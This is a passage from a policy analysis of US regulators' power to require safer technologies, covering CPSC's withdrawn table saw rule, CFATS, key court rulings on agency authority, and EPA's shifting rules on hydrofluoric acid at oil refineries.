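CPSC spent more than a decade trying to write a performance standard for table saws. The user of a table saw pushes wood into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, sometimes with a hand very close to the blade. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that blade contact sent 26,500 people to American emergency departments in 2017, 2,800 of them with amputations. An earlier CPSC estimate, which also included injuries treated elsewhere, was about 67,300 injuries a year, at a cost of $2.36 billion.

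A safer table saw had been on sale since 2004. Its manufacturer, SawStop, runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with a person changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade and drops it below the table. SawStop told CPSC that, by its own count, the system had activated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury. In 2003 SawStop's inventors had petitioned CPSC for a rule that would require this kind of protection on all table saws.

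Section 7 prevented CPSC from telling manufacturers to fit a brake, so it proposed a test in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. A probe standing in for a finger would move towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into it. This would give the saw about four thousandths of a second to react. CPSC's staff based the limit on work by UL, a private safety-standards organisation, which had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need much more complicated treatment. They subtracted half a millimetre because the probe had no outer layer of skin.

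The staff used a probe of conductive rubber, wired to a circuit that imitated the electrical properties of a human body. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a rival saw from Bosch cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres. A manufacturer with a different detection system could use another suitable probe.

The Power Tool Institute, a trade group for saw manufacturers, wanted additional tests at higher speeds because faster contact causes worse injuries. CPSC replied that these would be redundant because depth of cut increased linearly with speed. But it had shown this for only one SawStop model, and other designs might behave differently. CPSC also said that hands were unlikely to approach a blade faster than 0.368 metres per second, but this figure came from a submission by Stephen Gass, one of the SawStop petitioners. The test could probably distinguish a saw with a working brake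 from one without, but CPSC relied on the petitioners for more of its evidence than was ideal.

#### The patents

A much bigger problem was that SawStop held more than 100 patents. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, barred Bosch's saw. By 2023 CPSC could cite another system, the Felder Group's, which uses electromagnets to pull the blade below the table. But Felder offered it only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, and in May 2024 SawStop sued Felder too, as CPSC's two Republican members, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak, pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024).

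SawStop had offered to give up one important patent when the rule took effect, but not its others, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). The US government's small-business advocate wanted to know what licences would cost, and called CPSC's analysis of small firms deficient in SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024). In 2019, SawStop's parent company had declined to work out licence terms while the effort looked futile. In a reply, CPSC's *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, a commissioner took this as a sign that the firm would exploit a monopoly. That may be right, although a company has little reason to settle its prices before it knows whether there will be a rule.

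The proposal was therefore a performance standard in law but could have been close to a technology mandate in practice. CPSC hoped that rivals would develop other systems if manufacturers had 36 months to comply instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, and two SawStop patents had already expired. But it had no power to license patents or control prices. Congress had addressed this problem in the Clean Air Act, which lets a court order a patent owner to license a technology on reasonable terms if firms need it to meet certain standards and have no reasonable alternative. A similar power would have removed much of the monopoly objection.

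CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. It still estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, assuming the technology removed 90 percent of the cost of blade injuries.

#### The duty to prefer voluntary standards

Section 7 also requires CPSC to rely on a voluntary industry standard when that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to comply. Since 2010, UL's voluntary standard had required a new type of removable blade guard. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that voluntary standards were working and that CPSC therefore had to rely on them.

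CPSC's evidence on the guards was contradictory. Its 2017 study suggested that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws with the old type of guard. But the estimated number of blade injuries stayed at around 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2021, even as saws with the new guards became the majority.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If half of all saws had the new guards, and those saws were seven times safer, total injuries should have fallen by about 43 percent. CPSC's yearly estimates had a margin of error of roughly 20 percent, so a fall that large should have been visible. CPSC was probably right to trust the trend. People also take guards off to see the blade or to make certain cuts. In the trade group's own accident reports, more than half of the injured users whose saws came with the new guard had removed it.

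UL put a requirement for blade-stopping technology to a vote in 2015 and again in 2016, and both ballots failed. If either had passed, CPSC might not have needed a rule. The guard remained the voluntary standard, so CPSC had to prove that the guard was inadequate and that its own rule was the least burdensome way to adequately reduce the risk. A court could have disagreed on either point. Legal Newsline's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* reports that a federal appeals court had already struck down CPSC's 2022 standard for window-blind cords, which went further than a voluntary one, because its cost-benefit analysis was flawed.

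#### How the rulemaking ended

CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) records a four-to-one vote to have the staff prepare a final rule, with Feldman in the majority. By 2023 he was the only commissioner to vote against the revised proposal. In a dissent published by CPSC, he wrote that the agency did not know the status of most of the patents and risked creating a monopoly.

In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners, and a federal appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). Feldman, the acting chairman, announced in August 2025 that CPSC would drop the rule. Dziak resigned that month, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner (Mondaq, *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*). The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September,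 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025).

CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* gave general reasons about cost, consumer choice and competition. The National Consumers League viewed the costs very differently, estimating that blade injuries cost more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

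The statute gave opponents many points to contest and CPSC no way to deal with the patents, and the rulemaking took so long that the commission's membership changed before it ended. But the statute did not force CPSC to give up. A commission with different members might well have finished the rule, and a court might have upheld it.

### A regulator that could not insist on any one measure

Congress put a different kind of limit on the Department of Homeland Security. In 2006 it gave the department power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, which the department used to create the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Each plant had to assess its vulnerability to attack and write a security plan that met 18 broad performance standards, on subjects such as controlling access and preventing theft. The department could reject a plan for failing to meet these standards,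 but not for "the presence or absence of a particular security measure".

Suppose a plant stored chlorine beside a school. Officials could tell its managers that their fences, cameras and guards gave too little protection, but they could not make removing the chlorine a condition of approving the plant's security plan. In theory they could have set the performance standards so high that only a plant without chlorine would pass, but this would have been an obvious attempt to evade the restriction. The plant did have some incentive to switch, because plants that got rid of their dangerous chemicals could leave the programme.

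Congress chose this restriction deliberately. In 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the department require safer processes at the highest-risk plants where feasible, but the Senate did not pass it. When Congress renewed CFATS in 2014, it kept the restriction. Sewage and drinking-water works were exempt from the programme, so it would not have covered the chlorine once stored at Blue Plains.

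The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran CFATS, had to stop inspecting the roughly 3,200 plants in the programme and enforcing their security plans. It could still offer advice, and it encouraged firms to keep their security measures in place.

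The lapse is a good argument for inherently safer technology. Once inspections stop, a firm can cut its guard staff or let its cameras break without anyone in government knowing. A plant that has replaced its chlorine with bleach stays safer whether or not anyone inspects it, and switching back to chlorine would cost money.

### When the statute leaves the question open

Congress often gives an agency a purpose and some general powers without saying whether the agency may require a particular technology. From 1984 to 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a case about the Clean Air Act. Agencies could still lose, and in one case a performance standard exceeded the agency's powers.

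#### Supreme Beef v. USDA (2001)

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began testing meat plants for salmonella. A beef-grinding plant would fail if more than five of 53 samples contained the bacteria. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat bought from other firms, failed three rounds of tests. In one round, 47 percent of its samples were positive. USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, because a plant can't legally sell beef without inspection.

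Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, meat is adulterated if a firm has prepared, packed or held it "under insanitary conditions" that may have made it harmful. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that this gave USDA power over conditions inside the plant. The salmonella test did not measure those conditions, because the bacteria could have arrived in the meat that Supreme Beef bought. A plant could pass or fail because of its supplier, however clean it was. USDA had also accepted that salmonella in raw beef did not make it adulterated, since normal cooking kills the bacteria. The court therefore struck down the standard.

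After the ruling, USDA could keep testing, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing the tests. It could treat a failure only as a reason to look more closely at the plant's hygiene.

The court was right that the test was a poor measure of cleanliness. But to the public, a grinder that buys contaminated meat is as dangerous as one that contaminates it. Supreme Beef could have tested its deliveries or changed suppliers, which is the kind of solution a performance standard is supposed to encourage. The court's interpretation removed that pressure, because USDA had tried to regulate the end (clean meat) under a statute that regulated the means (clean conditions).

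#### West Virginia v. EPA (2022)

The Supreme Court went further in a case about carbon dioxide from existing power plants. EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 relied on another part of section 111, which also requires limits to reflect the "best system of emission reduction". EPA decided that the best system included replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar. It set limits so low that no existing coal plant could meet them with its own equipment. The owner would have to run the plant less, build or invest in cleaner plants, or buy credits from someone who had done so. EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

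The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not given EPA this power. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute. The majority thought it unlikely that Congress had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to let EPA decide how the country generates electricity.

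The Clean Power Plan's limits were performance standards in form, but the Court considered the methods EPA had used to calculate them. A regulator therefore can't avoid the limits on its mandate just by expressing an order as a number. The ruling did not stop EPA from basing limits on what a plant can do with better equipment, and the Court declined to decide whether a "system" could ever include anything beyond the plant.

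The Court also gave no clear threshold for what counts as a major question. An order requiring sewage works to use bleach probably would not qualify, because even at the highest conversion cost GAO found, the 85 large works in its survey that still used chlorine gas would have spent a total of about $1.1 billion. If a court struck down such an order, the more likely reason would be that the ordinary meaning of the statute doesn't cover it.

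#### Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024)

Two years later the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in a case about herring boats. A federal statute let the government put observers on board to check what the boats caught, but did not make clear whether herring crews had to pay them. The agency had decided that they did, at up to about $710 a day, and lower courts had accepted its view. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can learn from the agency's opinion, but the agency is no longer entitled to choose between reasonable readings just because a statute is ambiguous.

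This matters most when a statute does not mention technology. If EPA or OSHA reads its general power over safety to include choosing the process, the agency now has to persuade a court that this is the best reading. In a close case, it is more likely to lose than before 2024.

The Court recognized that a statute can expressly give an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and explained its decision properly. (Poor explanation was the main issue in the airbag litigation.) For this reason, OSHA's power to prescribe technological procedures "where appropriate" is likely to hold up fairly well in court, as is EPA's power under section 111(h), which depends on "the judgment of the Administrator".

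#### East Fork v. EPA (2026)

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), EPA has more explicit power to restrict a hazardous chemical. Section 6 lets it choose from measures ranging from warning labels to a complete ban, including control over how firms use a chemical. This power is hard to use because EPA has to prove a lot first. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of a ban on asbestos because EPA had not shown that it was the "least burdensome" way to protect the public, and EPA hardly used section 6 for the next 25 years. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, but EPA may still restrict a chemical only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, and before a ban it must consider whether feasible substitutes will be available.

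In 2024 EPA banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed workers. Manufacturers and trade groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, arguing that EPA had ignored limits on its authority (Inside EPA, *Industry Launches Sweeping Legal Attacks On Methylene Chloride Rule*, 2024). It was the first challenge to this kind of rule under the 2016 amendments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

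The court's decision in *East Fork v. EPA*, issued on 15 September 2026, dealt with how EPA must tailor its restrictions to the risk and weigh the alternatives, two questions that matter to any regulator that wants to force a change of technology. If tailoring means that EPA must show, for each use, that ventilation or an exposure limit would not be enough, EPA faces something close to the test that Congress removed in 2016. The duty to weigh alternatives is easier to defend, because a ban on one solvent is in effect an order to use something else, which may itself be flammable or toxic.

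The same court had already limited a different part of TSCA. EPA had ordered Inhance to stop fluorinating plastic containers, a process that created long-lasting toxic chemicals. The order relied on section 5, which covers significant new uses of a chemical. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a process Inhance had used for decades was not new, as Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* explains. The court pointed EPA to section 6 instead, which requires the agency to do much more work before it can act. Young argues in *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* that the judges put too much weight on cost in describing section 6, and so undermined what Congress had tried to do in 2016.

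### Should courts read safety statutes narrowly?

Supporters of reading statutes narrowly think elected legislators should make the largest choices. Closing coal plants affects jobs and electricity bills across whole regions, and voters can't remove the officials at EPA. This argument is strongest when Congress has considered a power and refused to grant it. If Homeland Security had used a vague phrase to claim the power to require safer chemical processes, it would have overridden Congress's decision to withhold that power.

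Firms also need to know the law before they invest. A chemical plant may run for 40 years, and its owner can't plan if an old statute might acquire a new meaning at any time. Under *Chevron*, the accepted meaning could change whenever a new president appointed new officials. This argument is strong in the Inhance case, because the company had used its process long before EPA called it a new use, though EPA replied that Inhance had not responded when the agency asked for comments. The argument is much weaker in *Supreme Beef*, where the limit was a published number.

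The main counterargument, which Justice Elena Kagan made in her dissent in *West Virginia*, is that Congress often writes broadly on purpose because it can't predict every hazard. Legislators in 1970 did not know which pollutants or technologies would matter 50 years later, so they told EPA to find the best system. If courts required a clear statement about each large new problem, Congress would have to foresee every one.

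Congress can pass a new law after a narrow ruling, but that may take decades or never happen. Fixing the asbestos problem in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) took 25 years. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) lapsed even though almost everyone in the House wanted to keep them. Until Congress acts, firms can keep using the older, more dangerous technology, although nobody has voted for that outcome either.

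The case for a narrow reading is therefore quite good when legislators debated a power and withheld it, but much weaker when they used broad words and later failed to act. Courts should also consider the harm a wrong decision could do. Wrongly blocking an expensive rule may lead to deaths the rule would have prevented, while wrongly allowing it may lead firms to spend billions on equipment that does little good. The major questions doctrine accounts for only the second kind of mistake, because it requires an agency to show more proof of its authority for a larger rule, however great the danger.

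### Agencies that narrow their own mandates

Agencies can also decide that they have less power than they once claimed. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. In 2009 EPA found that these gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks.

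In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding, along with the vehicle limits that depended on it. It argued that the act's section on vehicle emissions does not let it regulate those emissions because of global climate change. Like its opponents in *West Virginia*, it also argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the agency so large a decision. Environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. The 2007 decision gives them a strong argument, although EPA answers that the Court did not settle exactly what the agency must regulate.

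EPA has done something similar with toxic chemicals. In May 2025, three weeks before the hearing in *East Fork*, it told the Fifth Circuit that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes EPA's proposal to stop judging the risk of each chemical as a whole and to leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations. If EPA does not evaluate a use, it has no finding of risk to base a restriction on.

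An agency may read its mandate narrowly for honest reasons. Its lawyers may think that a court would reject the old interpretation and strike down a rule based on it, so the rule would protect nobody. But agency leaders who dislike a rule can also find it convenient to say that the law doesn't allow it, because they then don't have to argue that the rule is a bad idea. That position might be much harder to defend against the evidence.

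An agency's reason for dropping a rule also affects what later governments can do. If it drops the rule as a matter of policy, as CPSC did with table saws, new officials can propose it again. But if the agency says that the statute gives it no power, and a court agrees that this is the best reading, new officials are bound by that reading too. Before *Loper Bright*, they could sometimes have adopted a different reasonable interpretation. Now they would have to persuade the courts to abandon the earlier reading or Congress to change the law.

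## Hydrofluoric acid in oil refineries

Many refineries use hydrofluoric acid to make an ingredient of petrol, although others make the same ingredient with less dangerous chemicals. In its dispute with the oil industry over the acid, EPA said in 2024 that the Clean Air Act allowed it to require safer processes, but the rule it issued that year did not require them. In 2026 it proposed to drop most of that rule.

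### Alkylation and its catalysts

A refinery breaks heavy oil into smaller molecules to get more petrol from each barrel. Some of these molecules, such as propylene and butylene, are too small for petrol and are gases at room temperature. Alkylation joins them to another light gas, isobutane, to make a liquid called alkylate. Refiners value alkylate because it has a high octane rating, evaporates slowly and contains almost no sulphur. The reaction needs a strong acid as a catalyst, which makes the molecules combine without becoming part of the product.

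Most American refineries with an alkylation unit use either hydrofluoric acid (HF) or sulphuric acid. HF boils at about 19.5°C, so on a warm day leaking acid turns to gas. When oil companies and government scientists released some in the Nevada desert in 1986, almost all of it drifted downwind in a dense, low cloud. HF burns the lungs. It also passes through skin and binds to calcium in the body, which can stop the heart. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal to cut back the 2024 rule, describes it as lethal at 30 parts per million. In 1987 a crane at a refinery in Texas City dropped its load onto pipes connected to an HF tank. About 4,000 people had to leave their homes and about 1,000 went to hospital, though nobody died.

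Sulphuric acid also causes severe burns, but it stays liquid when it spills. In 2014 a refinery in Martinez, California, spilled about 84,000 pounds of it, which burned two workers but did not form a toxic cloud over the town. Refiners have used sulphuric acid for alkylation since before the Second World War, so it is commercially proven. Its main disadvantages are that the refinery has to chill the reaction and that the acid wears out much faster than HF, so the refinery needs frequent deliveries of fresh acid or its own plant to regenerate it.

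A newer option is an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at low temperatures and gives off almost no vapour. Chevron started up the first commercial unit at its Salt Lake City refinery in 2021. EPA also lists solid catalysts among the alternatives that refineries have successfully adopted, though they have a much shorter record than sulphuric acid.

Cost is a much bigger obstacle for refineries than it was for sewage works. EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing one HF unit. For the 43 refineries that EPA counted with such units in 2023, the total would be between $2.2 billion and $38.7 billion. Replacing every unit would probably cost well over the lower figure, because some of the cheaper projects would only modify a unit.

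Conversion also has risks. EPA warns that a new chemical or a major redesign can introduce hazards that operators don't recognise. More lorries carrying sulphuric acid would mean more spills on the road, but each spill would endanger only people very close to it. Giving up HF would very probably reduce the total risk to the public at a refinery in a city, but this is less clear at a remote refinery with few neighbours and a long delivery route.

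### The Philadelphia explosion

Early on 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow burst in the HF alkylation unit of the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. Propane and HF escaped and formed a large vapour cloud, which caught fire. Three explosions followed, and one threw a 19-ton piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't make rules, found that corrosion had left the elbow thinner than a credit card. Its steel contained more nickel and copper than that of neighbouring pipes, so it had corroded faster. Refinery staff had checked the thickness of other pipes in the unit, but not this elbow.

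In a letter to industry lawyers, EPA (2024) put the release at 5,239 pounds of HF. Water sprays caught 1,968 pounds and the other 3,271 went into the air. About 117,300 people lived within a mile. A few workers had minor injuries, and nobody outside the refinery is known to have been seriously hurt. In its last risk management plan before the accident, the refinery had calculated that a worst-case release could travel more than seven miles, over an area with more than a million people.

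Active safeguards did much to keep the release small, but one of them nearly failed. An operator in the control room quickly drained most of the acid into a separate vessel, but could not start the water spray pumps because the fire and explosions had damaged the controls. About 40 minutes passed before a worker went out and turned on a pump by hand. If the drainage system had also failed, the refinery would have had little left to stop a much larger release.

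In its 2022 report, CSB recommended that EPA give priority to inspecting HF alkylation units and change the Risk Management Program to require refineries to analyse whether safer technologies were practicable. Refineries would still decide whether to adopt them. CSB also asked EPA to consider HF for a risk evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which could eventually have led to restrictions, but it did not ask for an immediate ban.

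### The Risk Management Program rule from 1996 to 2026

CSB wanted to change the same rule that requires sewage works with large stocks of chlorine gas to write a risk management plan. EPA issued the rule under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. In those amendments Congress also told EPA to study HF, and EPA reported in 1993 that it saw no need for new legislation. In 1995 EPA asked for comments on whether to require inherently safer technology, but the final rule of 1996 did not require it.

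| Year | What EPA required on safer processes | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Nothing specific | Plants had to consider controls on hazards, but not a different process |
| 2017 | Analysis at refineries, chemical plants and paper mills | EPA repealed it before any plant had to comply |
| 2019 | Nothing specific | EPA replaced this rule in 2024 |
| 2024 | Analysis at refineries and chemical plants, and at least one new safeguard every five years at some of them | Plants must comply from 10 May 2027 |
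| 2026 (proposal) | Analysis for new processes only | Not final by late September 2026 |

The 2017 requirement began with an order that President Obama issued in 2013, a few months after a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. In response, EPA and OSHA promised not to require any particular technology, and they repeated that promise in their 2015 alert. The 2017 rule was consistent with it. A refinery would have had to study alternatives to HF and record whether they were practicable, but would not have had to adopt one.

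EPA published that rule a week before President Trump first took office and gave plants until 2021 or 2022 to comply, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In December 2019, six months after the Philadelphia explosion, EPA repealed the analysis requirement as no longer "reasonable or practicable", Mondaq reports.

The 2024 rule restored the analysis for refineries and chemical plants with processes in the program's strictest tier. It went further than the 2017 rule for those facilities that had HF alkylation units, were within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, or had recently had a reportable accident. EPA later counted 662 such facilities. Each had to assess whether inherently safer options were practicable and then adopt at least one safeguard in every five-year cycle.

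A plant had to use a passive measure, such as a dike or a blast wall. It could instead adopt an inherently safer process, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduced risk by at least as much. If no passive measure was practicable, the plant could use an active one, and if that was not practicable either, a procedural one. EPA explained in its letter that one measure per site was enough, however many separate hazard analyses the site carried out, so a refinery could comply with a single passive measure and keep all its HF.

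The proposal of 24 February 2026 would remove the requirement to adopt safer measures and would require analysis of them only for newly built processes, in any industry. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) attributes this change to EPA's long-held view that the best time for the analysis is during design. That view is sound engineering, but under the proposal none of the 43 refineries would have to review its existing HF unit.

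EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists the rule at the proposal stage. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, a legal group that opposes the changes, still described them as proposed on 24 September. The 2024 rule remains law for now, but no plant has yet had to comply with its provisions on safer technology. No federal duty to review safer processes under this program has taken effect since 1996.

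Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls the pattern "regulatory oscillation". This oscillation affects investment even when no rule is in force. A refinery that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a new alkylation unit expects to run it for decades. Each of the last three rules lasted less than five years before EPA replaced it or proposed to, so managers who wait for the next election before investing have been right so far.

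### What section 112(r)(7) allows

In May 2024 a coalition of trade groups, including the American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council, asked EPA to reconsider the 2024 rule. They argued, among other things, that EPA had no power to make existing plants adopt inherently safer technology. EPA refused the request in December 2024, largely because it thought the groups could have raised their objections earlier. It also responded to the argument about its authority, which depends on two paragraphs of section 112(r)(7) of the Clean Air Act.

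Paragraph (A) lets EPA make rules to prevent accidental releases, which may include "design, equipment, work practice, and operational requirements". The trade groups argued that "design" refers to new processes and can't mean that existing plants must abandon the ones they have. EPA replied that the paragraph expressly covers both design and operations. EPA has the stronger argument, because the paragraph doesn't limit design requirements to new plants, and operational requirements can only apply to plants that are already running. A court might still doubt that Congress used the one word "design" to let EPA order a refinery rebuilt.

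Paragraph (B)(i) requires EPA to issue "reasonable regulations" that prevent releases "to the greatest extent practicable". They "shall cover the use, operation, repair, replacement, and maintenance of equipment" that detects or controls releases. The trade groups read this as a complete list, and it does not mention closing down an existing process to install another. EPA answered that "use" and "operation" include existing plants, and that the power to require "replacement" of equipment includes the power to require better equipment.

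EPA's answer is convincing for a passive safeguard such as a dike, which is plainly equipment to control a release. It is less convincing for the catalyst in an alkylation unit, whose purpose is to make petrol. But "shall cover" normally introduces what a rule must include, and the trade groups had to read it as "shall cover only". The broader instruction to prevent releases as far as practicable could still support a change of process.

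Paragraph (B)(ii) requires each plant's risk management plan to include a program for preventing releases, with "safety precautions and maintenance". EPA argued that a safer process is a kind of safety precaution. That reading is possible, but "precautions" is a weak basis for such a large power, especially when it is paired with "maintenance".

EPA also relied on the conference report that Congress wrote to explain the final version of the 1990 amendments. The report says that hazard assessments must review measures including "process changes or substitution of materials". This is good evidence that Congress wanted plants to consider safer processes, but weaker evidence that EPA can make them adopt one, since the passage describes a review.

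The parties disagreed about cost too. Under the 2024 rule, a plant could not reject a measure as impracticable "based solely on evidence of reduced profits or increased costs". The trade groups said that whether something is "practicable", in the ordinary sense of the word, depends partly on whether it is worth its cost. They quoted the phrase "not practicable due to . . . economic limitations" from another part of section 112. EPA pointed out that they had left out the words "technical and", so under the full phrase a measure is arguably impracticable only if it is infeasible on both technical and economic grounds.

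EPA said that plants could still reject a measure whose cost was prohibitive. But it conceded that if only one passive measure was practicable, the rule could force a plant to choose it, even if it was expensive and a much cheaper combination of measures was nearly as safe. This could happen only in unusual circumstances, but it is the trade groups' best example of an unreasonable result.

The trade groups' last argument was that a requirement for inherently safer technology at all plants would raise a major question, for which EPA would need clear authority from Congress. They added that Congress had repeatedly declined to grant such a power, as it did for chemical security under CFATS. EPA had already stated in the 2024 rule that its authority to require inherently safer technology was "clear on the face of the statute". In its letter, however, it replied that the question was premature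 because its rule "does not mandate IST/ISD at all". (IST/ISD stands for inherently safer technology or inherently safer design.)

These two positions are consistent, but together they left EPA's claim untested. A court reviewing the 2024 rule would mostly have to decide whether EPA can require dikes and blast walls, an easier case for EPA to win. If EPA had ordered refineries to give up HF, it would have risked a ruling that it had no such power, which would have bound later administrations as well. The cautious approach made legal sense, but it meant that even the strongest version of the rule let refineries keep the acid.

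### Cost, evidence and the 2026 proposal

EPA's reasons for the 2026 proposal are not mainly legal. EPA affirms in the proposal that both paragraphs authorize it to require an analysis of safer technologies. It does not withdraw its earlier claim that it can require plants to adopt them, and it says it could still seek safer technology through enforcement against individual plants with poor records. Unlike the repeal of the endangerment finding, the proposal therefore leaves a later administration free to bring back the 2024 requirements.

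EPA instead bases the proposal on cost, a lack of evidence, and its wish to match OSHA's rule on chemical processes. The trade groups had complained, citing EPA's own estimates, that having to adopt safeguards would cost $169 million to $205 million a year. EPA now says the $205 million figure came from a calculation error and should have been $167 million.

In the 2024 rule, EPA compared these costs with those of accidents at every plant in the program, an estimated $540 million a year. At the plants that would have to adopt safeguards, accidents cost about $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The safeguards would have to prevent 60 percent of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75 percent if the cost of the analyses is included. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

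EPA is right that $278 million is the better figure for this comparison. About $455 million of the $540 million was damage to the firms' own property, which they already have good reason to avoid. But both totals leave out a lot, including lost production and the fall in value of nearby homes.

The 2024 letter cites Guignet and colleagues' study of home sales near the program's plants from 2004 to 2019. The study estimated that accidents with effects beyond the plant fence had reduced the value of nearby homes by $39.5 billion, or about $2.5 billion a year. The plants that would have to adopt safeguards had 27 percent of such accidents in EPA's more recent data. If those plants also caused 27 percent of the losses in home value, that would add about $670 million a year to the $278 million. The analyses and safeguards would then have to prevent only about 22 percent of the damage.

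This rough estimate probably overstates the benefit. House prices may fall after an accident because buyers learn about a danger that was already there, and later buyers gain from the lower price. Still, it shows that EPA's 75 percent depends heavily on what the agency chose to count.

The averages also leave out the disaster that people fear most from HF. Suppose a release killed 1,000 people. At $12 million per death, about the value that American agencies use, the deaths alone would cost $12 billion. That averages $120 million a year if it happens once a century, and $12 million a year if it happens once in a thousand years. The difference could decide whether the rule was worthwhile, but ten years of accident records are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth.

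EPA's other main evidence is that reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of plants also fell slightly, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate fell by 41 percent rather than 45. This suggests that many plants were improving without the new requirements, but it does not rule out that the requirements would have improved safety further.

The improvement was also uneven. Accidents fell by 30 percent, from 50 to 35, at the 662 plants that would have to adopt safeguards, and by 53 percent, from 97 to 46, at all the others. The 662 plants made up about 6 percent of the total in 2023 but had 43 percent of the accidents. This is partly because a recent accident was one of the ways a plant could enter the group. Even so, the figures don't support EPA's suggestion that the 2024 rule was aimed at plants that were mostly doing well.

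EPA similarly argues that most of the 43 refineries with HF units manage the risk effectively, because six of them accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs over ten years. In those 430 refinery-years, no release killed large numbers of neighbours. By the 3/n rule, this record can't rule out a rate of 1 in 143 a year at each refinery, which would mean such a disaster somewhere in the country every three or four years. If about 50 refineries have used HF for 80 years without one, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 1,300 a year, or one disaster every 30 years across today's 43 refineries. Even this longer record leaves far too much uncertainty to establish that the refineries are safe.

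Opponents of the proposal point to the total harm. Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents at the program's plants since 2004, with 113 deaths and about 764,000 people who had to evacuate or shelter indoors. These figures show that chemical accidents remain a serious problem, but not how many of them a safer-technology rule would have prevented. EPA complains about this gap in the evidence.

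But EPA helped create that gap in the data. It repealed the 2017 duties before any plant had to comply, and it now proposes to do the same to the 2024 duties. If EPA insists on national data before it keeps such a rule, but always repeals the rule before plants comply, the data will never be collected. EPA could instead require the analysis first at a limited group of plants, such as the 43 refineries, and publish the results.

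### Does a duty to analyse change anything?

State pollution laws provide the best evidence on what happens when companies must study safer options but need not adopt them. In the early 1990s several American states began to require factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used records from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare states with and without such laws. She found that plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than comparable plants elsewhere, and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The difference seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because managers had made the easy changes by then.

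This is fairly strong evidence that analysis can change what firms do. Bennear compared changes over time, so permanent differences between states are unlikely to explain the result. But some states that required planning also offered technical help, which may account for part of the effect. The plants also estimated and reported their own releases.

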